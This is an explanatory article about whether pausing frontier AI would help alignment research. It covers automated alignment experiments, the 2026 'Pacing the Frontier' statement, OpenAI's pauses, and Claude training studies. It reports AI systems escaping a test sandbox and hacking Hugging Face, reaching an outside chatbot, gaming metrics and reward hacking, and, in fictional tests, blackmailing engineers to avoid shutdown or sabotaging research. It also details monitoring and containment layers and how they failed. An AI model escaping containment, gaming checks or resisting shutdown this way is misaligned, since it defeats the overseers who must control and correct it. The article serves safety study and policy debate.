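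A reader asked how the AIs would become competent at philosophy, which they would need for the hardest questions. A co-author conceded that this might be very difficult and said he wished they had thought and written about it more carefully. He said that under Plan A, many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for years and would "hopefully" make progress. On this question, Plan A, the most detailed of the plans, also assumes that people will use the extra time well.

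### AI systems can already fix faults that a test can measure

The best evidence that AIs can do alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten common faults to correct in small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could read about each other's attempts.

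For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Chen and colleagues combined the three to five tests for each fault by taking their geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. For instance, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third would get 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. These are the best results:

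| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
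| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents didn't know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

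Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a human result of 20%. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

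The study acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the humans. They could not see a result and try again, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts per fault and counted only the best. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size wouldn't explain the deception result, but it would matter for the sycophancy result.

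The check for side effects was also fairly weak. The agents' methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed, because the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Among the 1,601 methods, the researchers found 39 attempts to cheat. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

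A smaller experiment resembles Plan A's chain of trust more closely. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples, and the corrected model scored 65% on an audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do much of the measurable work of aligning a stronger one, at least when the two are close in ability and people have already identified the faults.

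These results make Kokotajlo's stage of ordinary science look feasible, as does an earlier experiment. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine AI agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers.

### Research that nobody can mark

In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm an AI's answer, and for the ten faults a set of tests could score it. Conceptual alignment research often has no such check. For example, someone might argue that a method that keeps expert-level AIs honest will also keep a superintelligence honest. No experiment on existing systems can settle this, so people have to judge the argument, and they may not discover a mistake until someone has built the superintelligence.

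*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of how well AI models judge research ideas. The test has 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, and models had to pick the one in each pair that experienced safety researchers would prefer. Anthropic explains that it had no better standard than human opinion, so the test uses only pairs on which the researchers largely agreed. The best model chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human would manage 77%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so the best model did hardly better than chance.

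A reader of the *TASTE* summary objected that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models were run with little reasoning and no web search. More effort might well raise both scores. Even a perfect score would show only that a model's judgments match those of today's experts, who may all be making the same mistake.

Poor judgement matters more when AIs produce research in huge quantities. Suppose AIs propose 1,000 solutions to a conceptual problem, and 10 are right. Even impressive reviewers, who accept 90% of the right solutions and only 5% of the wrong ones, would accept 9 right solutions and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted solution would have a 15% chance of being right. A second review, equally good and independent, would raise that to 77%. But if the second group of reviewers had the same blind spots as the first, they would accept the same wrong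 solutions, and a billion AI researchers would mainly increase the number of wrong solutions accepted.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this worry to safety cases. AI agents could assemble increasingly sophisticated evidence that their successor is safe, and persuade the researchers in charge, when the successor is badly misaligned. This could happen even if none of the agents was trying to deceive anyone. Kokotajlo's expert-level AIs would be honest, which removes the danger of sabotage but not the danger of honest mistakes.

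People can miss errors even when they have a metric to check. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact studied the logs of its own automated research in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In one fairly successful run, a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

The most promising response is to use AIs on measurable problems first, so that they improve the methods of checking research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends this, and distinguishes judging research by its output from judging it by the process that produced it. Researchers could, for instance, plant errors in sound arguments and measure which review methods catch them. Plan A would give them years to do this, but they would still have to extrapolate from planted errors to errors that nobody had thought of.

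### Plan S, and the case for building the researchers later

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with Plan S, a halt on all frontier progress meant to last at least a few years. Lifland, speaking only for himself, ranks Plan S below Plan A but above the plans that need less political will. The project is most sympathetic to a version in which the world stops for at least three to five years, thinks about how to proceed, and then resumes more slowly than in Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040* says the choice depends on how stable the deal is and on whether more capable AIs would help with safety or mainly add danger. Someone who expects the treaty to last and doubts that more capable AIs would be safe or useful should choose Plan S.

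Supporters of Plan S reply that it is much easier to carry out. Officials enforcing a halt only have to refuse new training, whereas under Plan A they have to decide repeatedly whether the next, more capable model is safe. Nobody knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones, and a single wrong approval at the expert level could be fatal. MIRI expects that people would approve AIs that only seem aligned before any trustworthy AI researchers existed. Some critics also doubt Plan A's benefit, because the tasks AIs do well are not the ones holding alignment research back. The results on judging proposals support these critics, at least for now.

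Kokotajlo concedes that a misjudgement is possible. Even if governments carried out Plan A, he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. But he thinks expert-level AIs are weak enough to control and useful enough to transform the economy. He also argues that legal projects need to keep advancing to stay ahead of any secret projects.

Davidson, who earlier argued that the world can pause only a few times, objects that Plan A lets countries build many more chips while it restricts the research that would use them. He compares these chips to dry tinder, because companies could use all of them at once if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, AI would improve about six times more slowly. If that also holds in the other direction, ten times as many chips would compress a year of dangerous progress into two months. To address this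 risk, Plan A would put new data centres where the rival power can destroy them if the deal breaks down.

Kokotajlo has some sympathy for limiting chips instead, but sees a drawback for alignment research. A safe design might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, and plentiful chips could provide that power.

The project has also tried out Plan A in about ten role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. These usually went better than its exercises without a deal. But in roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. Few researchers could work with the AIs, and the AIs could not do alignment research themselves, so alignment research made little progress in several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. The exercises are weak evidence, because the project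 team chose the rules and played some of the games to develop its own ideas. They do illustrate that a freeze can achieve little if the rules keep researchers away from the models.

Plan A also gives companies little reason to do the research. *A short summary of AI 2040* criticizes the plan for hardly discussing incentives for safety work, although it succeeds only if someone solves alignment. A company that has to publish every discovery gains less from making one. Governments could pay for the work directly, but they would need to decide which of the AIs' proposals to fund, which again requires someone who can tell good safety research from bad.

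Kokotajlo does not claim to know which plan governments would find easier to adopt. He says he might support something like Plan S instead if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable.

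## The 2026 statement by laboratory staff and OpenAI's own pauses

On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after the AI Futures Project released Plan A, employees of the companies that Plan A would slow down published a much shorter text, "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing the Frontier" contains hardly any research plan. Before it was published, OpenAI had already stopped some of its work because one of its models had escaped from a test environment, and it stopped more in August and September. These pauses left a record of what people did when development stopped.

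### Who signed, and what they requested

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both companies endorsed the text. In a count that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

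The signatories think AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to a government because a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

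Developing such tools is also research. MIRI lists rerunning a data centre's declared jobs as one method for its treaty. Mowshowitz points to work by MIRI showing that an inspector can reproduce a model's activations bit for bit if the operator reports enough about how the job ran. By the 3/n rule, 300 randomly chosen reruns without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that the operator had falsified less than 1% of its declarations. This task has a method and a clear test of success, but it would only help to enforce a slowdown, not make any model safer.

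In their comments, the signatories agreed on little beyond the request. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes wanted the option of a slowdown until people could test whether an AI would keep behaving well when it matters. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. A colleague of his opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, rejected the suspicion that signatories were advertising their products or hoping for rules that would hurt competitors. He had signed because he agreed with the text, and he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere.

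### Soares's objections to the three uses of time

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement clause by clause, including the three uses of time the signatories named, and thezvi reprinted most of his criticism with replies.

Soares approved of the statement's warning about automated research and its admission that society may need to buy time. He disliked the opening, in which the signatories call a much better future possible but "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because it presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care.

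Soares thought "address emerging risks" was the best of the three uses, but ambiguous. Most readers will think of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The signatories may mean future AIs that hide their tracks, copy themselves and eventually displace humanity. The difference matters for research because engineers can repair a test environment, but he thinks the only way to address the larger danger is not to build such AIs.

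He thought "develop security measures" would be futile once AIs were rapidly improving themselves, and feared the phrase would make the problem look manageable by ordinary means. He thought "strengthen oversight" sounded nice but asked how it would solve anything. He would have replaced all three with an option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control, which is franker about the danger but gives researchers even less to do.

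Mowshowitz accepted much of this and strongly preferred Soares's replacement. He still defended the published text, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures and the ambiguity was deliberate. He argued that security and oversight help on the margin, and that people who accept these measures as necessary can learn later that they are not sufficient. When the policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out that the signatories had not said what an intervention would look like, Mowshowitz answered that describing one would have been a serious mistake.

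The defence is politically convincing, because a text that both Carroll and an opponent of stopping could sign had to be vague about what the time was for. But that vagueness also means the 1,324 signatures are not evidence that the signatories agree on any research. Soares's objection to security is also mainly about superintelligence. Plan A relies on containment and monitoring in its early years, when the AIs are still weak enough for these to work, and OpenAI needed both that summer.

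### What OpenAI stopped

In July, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI model got around the controls that isolated it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 20 September, an agent in an offline training environment found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot.

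OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first three pauses in the table. The dates of the last pause come from *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes OpenAI's November account in detail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the scope of that pause and the terms for restarting.

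| What stopped | How long | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; some jobs resumed fairly quickly, others were still waiting in mid-August | Each job had to meet new security rules |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Engineers had to secure the research environments and extend monitoring |
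| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs had to provide more evidence of alignment |
| Training, evaluating and running the most capable models with tools | 20 September to 1 October | Engineers had to confirm their repairs and run further simulated attacks |

The two pauses of known length add up to 25 days, about a seventh of the six months proposed in the 2023 letter. Neither stopped the whole company. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August and released Astra on 3 September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

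### What the engineers built

In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI now has a central switch for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the switch fails. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. If someone had used it on seeing the September alert, the agent would have run for at most 19 minutes instead of almost three hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes passed before anyone noticed the problem, so faster detection would now help more than a faster switch.

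The company made several other changes between July and November:

- It trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what a model can touch, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network.
- Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.
- Detectors read a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they have to pause the job. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models.
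- A model has to pass a safety review before employees may use it outside the isolated environment, and another before its release. The tests cover both alignment and how easily people can monitor the model.

During the September pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

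Outsiders could check much of this work, for example by ordering a halt and timing it. Containment is harder to measure. After the September incident, OpenAI blocked the route to the internet in two independent layers. If each layer stops 99% of attempts and they really are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. But if a tenth of the first layer's failures come from a weakness that the second layer shares, the rate is

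0.01 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. Engineers could estimate the overlap by switching off one layer at a time in a test environment and recording which attacks get past each.

It isn't clear how much of this work needed a pause. While training was stopped, engineers could repair the research environment without a model running in it. But OpenAI didn't announce the central switch until 9 November, more than five weeks after training resumed, so the engineers may well have finished it while development continued.

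### Did alignment advance?

OpenAI reported much less on alignment. In August it was applying its "core alignment techniques" at more stages of training. It was improving the reward models that score behaviour, training models to be more honest about their actions, and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. This work may well have made its models behave better, but it extended methods the company already had, and the August account gives no before-and-after measurements. To show an advance, OpenAI could have trained two copies of a model, one with the extended methods and one without, and compared how often each cheated on new tasks.

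OpenAI planned a new training run with further alignment improvements instead of resuming training of the model from the September incident, which suggests that it was not confident it could correct that model. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. Developers can use such tests to stop a bad release without learning from them how to train a better model.

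Shortly after the August pause, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November, OpenAI still held that alignment alone could not yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so its *Managing frontier AI risk* puts containment first at that stage.

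The pauses probably also delayed some alignment research. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure environments before other work, which implies that some of those jobs had been waiting. The September pause also covered evaluations. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, but extra staff or chips are of limited use to researchers who are not allowed to run the models they study. A laboratory that wanted to use a freeze for research would have to prepare secure environments beforehand.

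OpenAI's two pauses each lasted less than three weeks and were called for other reasons, so it would be unfair to expect a scientific advance from them. One person whom thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but now believes six extra months might be decisive, because AI agents have greatly sped up the best interpretability and alignment researchers he knows. OpenAI's pauses did not test that idea, because they were too short and because in September the company stopped using its most capable agents with tools.

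### The limits of OpenAI's own account

Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from OpenAI, which also decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to resume. The company did not say which two weeks the August pause covered. Condon reported that OpenAI decided on the September pause on the 25th, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later said that pause began on the 20th, possibly because it stopped different work on different days.

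Engineers can also fix only the faults they know about. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the break-in at Hugging Face. A pause before July would not have fixed that fault unless someone had gone looking for it.

Independent evidence is growing. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July incident. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessments began after both pauses had ended, but the assessors could examine the next one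 as it happens.

OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage against other companies, so it has a reason to keep the next one short. It now wants all laboratories to follow shared rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each agreed level of capability that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the first level should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

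## Whether the research could be done on models that have stopped improving

OpenAI's pauses were too short to show what happens to alignment research when models stay the same for years. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that the research would get worse during a freeze, which is meant to give researchers more time for it.

### Belrose's argument

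In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), she reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Developers need a feedback loop, in which they see a model misbehave, choose a correction, apply it and look again.
2. A pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.
3. The methods that improved alignment also made models more capable, so alignment research may not be able to flourish while capabilities stand still.
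4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. Those years amounted to a pause, and alignment research achieved very little in them.
5. Another pause would probably bring another "winter", in which false but plausible ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment refutes them.

Whether GPT-4 was already well aligned depends on the definition of alignment. Belrose counts an assistant as aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if someone can trick it into saying something harmful, since even the best humans can be tricked. But some models fail even this definition. The programming system that Song and colleagues describe, which wrote "let's hack" and exploited its tests, was not trying to do what its developers wanted.

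Her best example of alignment and capability advancing together is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method turned programs that only continued a text into helpful assistants. But developers applied it to models they had already trained, so a limit on the size of training runs would not have prevented its invention, though a ban on every method that makes models more useful might have. The example is a better argument against restricting research methods, as MIRI's treaty would, than against freezing the size of models.

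For the years before 2020, Belrose cites MIRI's admission that its research had failed, and Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which an AI has to learn what a person wants instead of pursuing a fixed goal. She calls this work mostly irrelevant to modern AI, citing a review by Russell's former student Rohin Shah. Shah replied in the discussion under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that this was not his view. He said that today's chatbots behave much like the assistants the theory described, although he doubted that the theory had much to do with it.

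### Had researchers run out of work?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who weakly opposed a pause, asked Belrose whether she really thought there was nothing left to do until stronger models came out. Another participant, Greg Colbourn, guessed that research on GPT-4 alone could fill hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Chris Leong pointed out that very few people had worked on alignment before 2020, which would explain much of the slow progress. Belrose answered that she expected research of considerably lower quality, not a return to pure theory.

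Zach Furman argued that early alignment research may well have been less helpful than today's because researchers did not know what kind of system would lead to general AI. That reason may no longer apply. Most researchers now expect general AI to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so at least some of what they learn from a frozen model should carry over to its successors.

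Tom McGrath, who had studied how the chess program AlphaZero represents human concepts, held a view closer to Belrose's. He would rather have one year of current progress than ten years of pre-2018 research, because researchers now have good models to study. But they would still have those models during a freeze, so his comparison does not show that a freeze would return the research to its pre-2018 state.

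Jack Malde accepted that alignment research would suffer, but noted that capabilities would stop advancing too. What matters is how much researchers know when a dangerous system arrives, and they can know more by then even if they learn less each year. Suppose that research during a freeze of T years runs at a fraction q of its usual pace, and that AI then jumps ahead by Δ years of ordinary progress. Researchers are better off if

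q × T > Δ.

At the rate of progress that Belrose assumes for chips, they would be four times better after a five-year freeze. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Together with Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth in training compute, this makes ordinary progress about 14-fold a year. Better chips alone would then cause a jump of

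log 4 / log 14 ≈ 0.5 years,

and research at a tenth of its usual pace would make up for it. If algorithms also kept improving at full speed during the freeze, the jump would be about two and a half years, and research would have to run at half its usual pace. That is a good reason to restrict research on algorithms, but the same restrictions could slow the safety research.

The calculation depends on researchers learning something true. Belrose thinks the theories of the 2010s may have done more harm than good by spreading misleading ideas. If research during a freeze had the same effect, researchers would end up worse off however long the freeze lasted.

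### How long is slower research worth waiting for?

In a 2026 essay, the tenth in his series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith considers the related objection that delay has downsides even if everyone obeys the rules. People die in the meantime whom safe superintelligence might have saved, and civilisation remains exposed to dangers such as engineered pandemics. He estimates an individual's background risk of death at 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at 0.1% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile if each extra year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

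Suppose the risk starts at 20%, the first year of research lowers it by 3 points, and each later year lowers it by two-thirds as much as the year before. Someone who cares only about people alive today should stop waiting after four years, when the risk is still about 13%. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation should wait nine years, but the risk would still be about 11%. If the research has diminishing returns like these, people might have to resume development while it is still very dangerous, or find a different kind of research.

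Carlsmith therefore warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total agreement before development resumes. His warning applies to PauseAI's conditions for ending a pause and, to some extent, to those in the Statement on Superintelligence. A supporter of either could reply that nobody should accept an 11% chance of extinction to avoid delay, and that people could use the extra years to reduce the other dangers. Carlsmith agrees that reducing them would strengthen the case for waiting.

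### Which tasks need which models

The pace of research during a freeze would vary greatly by task. Some of the proposed work needs no frontier model, some needs only existing models, and some cannot begin until there are stronger models.

| Task | Who proposed it | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recover a sorting algorithm from a small trained network | Tegmark and Omohundro | No frontier model |
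| Decide which risks are acceptable and specify them precisely | Dalrymple and colleagues | No frontier model |
| Build better technology for monitoring chips | MIRI | No frontier model |
| Learn to read and edit the chemical marks on DNA | Benson-Tilsen | No frontier model |
| Find the signal by which a model recognises tests, and suppress it | Nanda | Existing models |
| Compare AI systems with remote workers on the same jobs | ControlAI | Existing models |
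| Find training exercises that a model can pass only by cheating | AI Futures Project | Existing models |
| Have expert-level AIs solve alignment | AI Futures Project | Stronger models |
| Show that AIs are trustworthy enough for handoff | Greenblatt and Larsen | Stronger models |
| Solve alignment problems that appear only in more advanced systems | MIRI | Stronger models |

Methods developed on existing models may not work on later ones. For example, a team can suppress an existing model's ability to recognize that it is being tested and measure the result, but it can only guess whether the same method will work on the next model. Anthropic has argued that safety researchers should work with frontier models partly because a correction may stop working as models grow.

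### Theory and small experiments: Resolution

Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in 2026, originally as Sequent, to work on the alignment of superintelligence. Its co-founder and chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who previously did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He wants AI development to slow down now, but Resolution's plan does not depend on a freeze. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

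In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving describes the task as "buying the future", or finding out today how a superintelligence would behave. He gives three ways to do it. The first is to experiment on the strongest models available, which is mostly what AI companies do. The second is to design a small experiment around a problem that researchers expect to matter later. The third is to describe the future system mathematically and work out what would follow. Resolution will concentrate on small experiments and mathematics.

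Much of the mathematics concerns scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their human supervisors. In one method, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and developers reward the winner. The method works only if honesty is the best strategy. Resolution would like to prove that such training makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare once there is enough data and training time. The proof would rely on simplifying assumptions, since Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks. It would then try to change how developers train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

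Irving's best example of a problem with debate came from an experiment on people. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had human debaters argue about the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found ways to win dishonestly, changed the rules to prevent them, and tried again. Eventually the debaters found a strategy she could not prevent, in which a dishonest debater made an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the mistake. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the honest debater has time to check 20, the chance of finding a single false step is 2%. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest one could say the same about a sound argument.

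This result matters to anyone who hopes to supervise superintelligence by debate, and according to Irving the problem still has no good solution. Barnes's experiment also had the kind of feedback loop that Belrose considers essential, although it needed no AI model.

Theorists now have better tools than they had before 2020. Reed (2026), who conducted the interview, summarises Irving's view that theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. Researchers could keep using existing models for this work during a freeze. Resolution also plans to test its theories by experiment, which should help guard against the false orthodoxies that Belrose fears. It admits that people still have to choose the right definitions and questions, and that none of its approaches is highly likely to succeed alone.

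Even a negative result would be useful during a freeze. If someone proved that a popular training method must fail under realistic conditions, governments would have a specific reason not to approve it.

### What older models can still teach

A recent study of older Claude models is good evidence that researchers can learn from models that have stopped improving. In some tests with fictional scenarios, these models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behaviour, even in situations unlike the training examples. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had finished pre-training both models before it published the blackmail tests, so their pre-training data could not have included reports of those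 tests.

These are the average rates of misbehaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 on the three tests:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

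The last result is the most encouraging because its training examples differ most from the tests. In the training conversations, the AI only advises a person who has to make a decision, whereas in the tests it has to act itself, using software tools. Training on these conversations took about one twenty-eighth as much text as training on the largest set of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

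The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, which is still far too high for a model that people would trust with important work.

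None of this required a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice conversations itself. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 3 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula for training compute, far below the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval. A laboratory could run hundreds of such experiments during a freeze.

The study also partly supports Belrose. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. It had worked well enough for chatbots, but its weakness became visible when models started to act on their own. If development had stopped a few years earlier, researchers might have concluded that the training worked and had no reason to look further. They could have built artificial situations to search for the weakness, but only if they had suspected it existed.

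Success on one set of tests can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations similar to the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very unlike the tests it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on such tests is likely to correct the tested behavior without fixing the underlying problem. Training on the conversations about ethical dilemmas carried over to other situations much better, so the results seem to depend heavily on the kind of training.

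Generalization is a good subject to study during a freeze. One team could train a model on a single kind of situation, and another could measure its behaviour in twenty kinds that the first team had not seen. If the second team kept finding failures, the training method would not be ready. If it found none, researchers would know that the training carries over to new situations, but not whether it would also work on a more capable model.

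### Questions that need a stronger model

Irving expects a sharp change when AI systems become better than the people who supervise them, and all existing evidence comes from before that point. He told 80,000 Hours that good behaviour can fail to carry over even between ordinary tasks. Around 2022, a DeepMind model called Sparrow learned to answer factual questions without being racist, but when its developers also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Today's models generalize better, but Irving does not think anyone should count on that when models become superhuman.

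Debate has the same limitation. People can argue for hours, but Irving says that current models become inaccurate after a few exchanges. Researchers would therefore learn little about debates between superintelligences from experiments on frozen models, even after many years.

Carlsmith would address this by restraining development in stages, much as Plan A does, with a safety standard for each step. In the discussion of Belrose's essay, Larks had suggested a smaller version in which researchers could work on existing models for about six months, then test their results by allowing some progress. This would restore the feedback loop, and frequent small steps would make a sudden jump less likely.

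Elmore's idea of predicting capabilities in advance would also work for behaviour. Before each step, researchers could publish a prediction of how often the next model would cheat after a certain kind of training. But even if all the earlier predictions were right, the last step, to a system more capable than its supervisors, could still differ from the steps before it.

International cooperation would make these steps harder. An American company might have to reveal its training methods to an agency with Chinese staff to show that its next model is safe, and a Chinese company would face the same problem. Carlsmith thinks countries could share safety research more easily than the details of their models, but even safety research can reveal valuable secrets. An agency that approved no new models would avoid the problem, but researchers would never get stronger models to study.

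He also doubts that restraint could last for decades. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a freeze, but he still thinks a few years is much more realistic than several decades. That is too short for most plans to enhance human intelligence, which he expects to take more than ten years. He would use the time mainly for alignment research, including research by AI systems, and disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical work to focus on a ban.

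### What a freeze adds when the weights are already public

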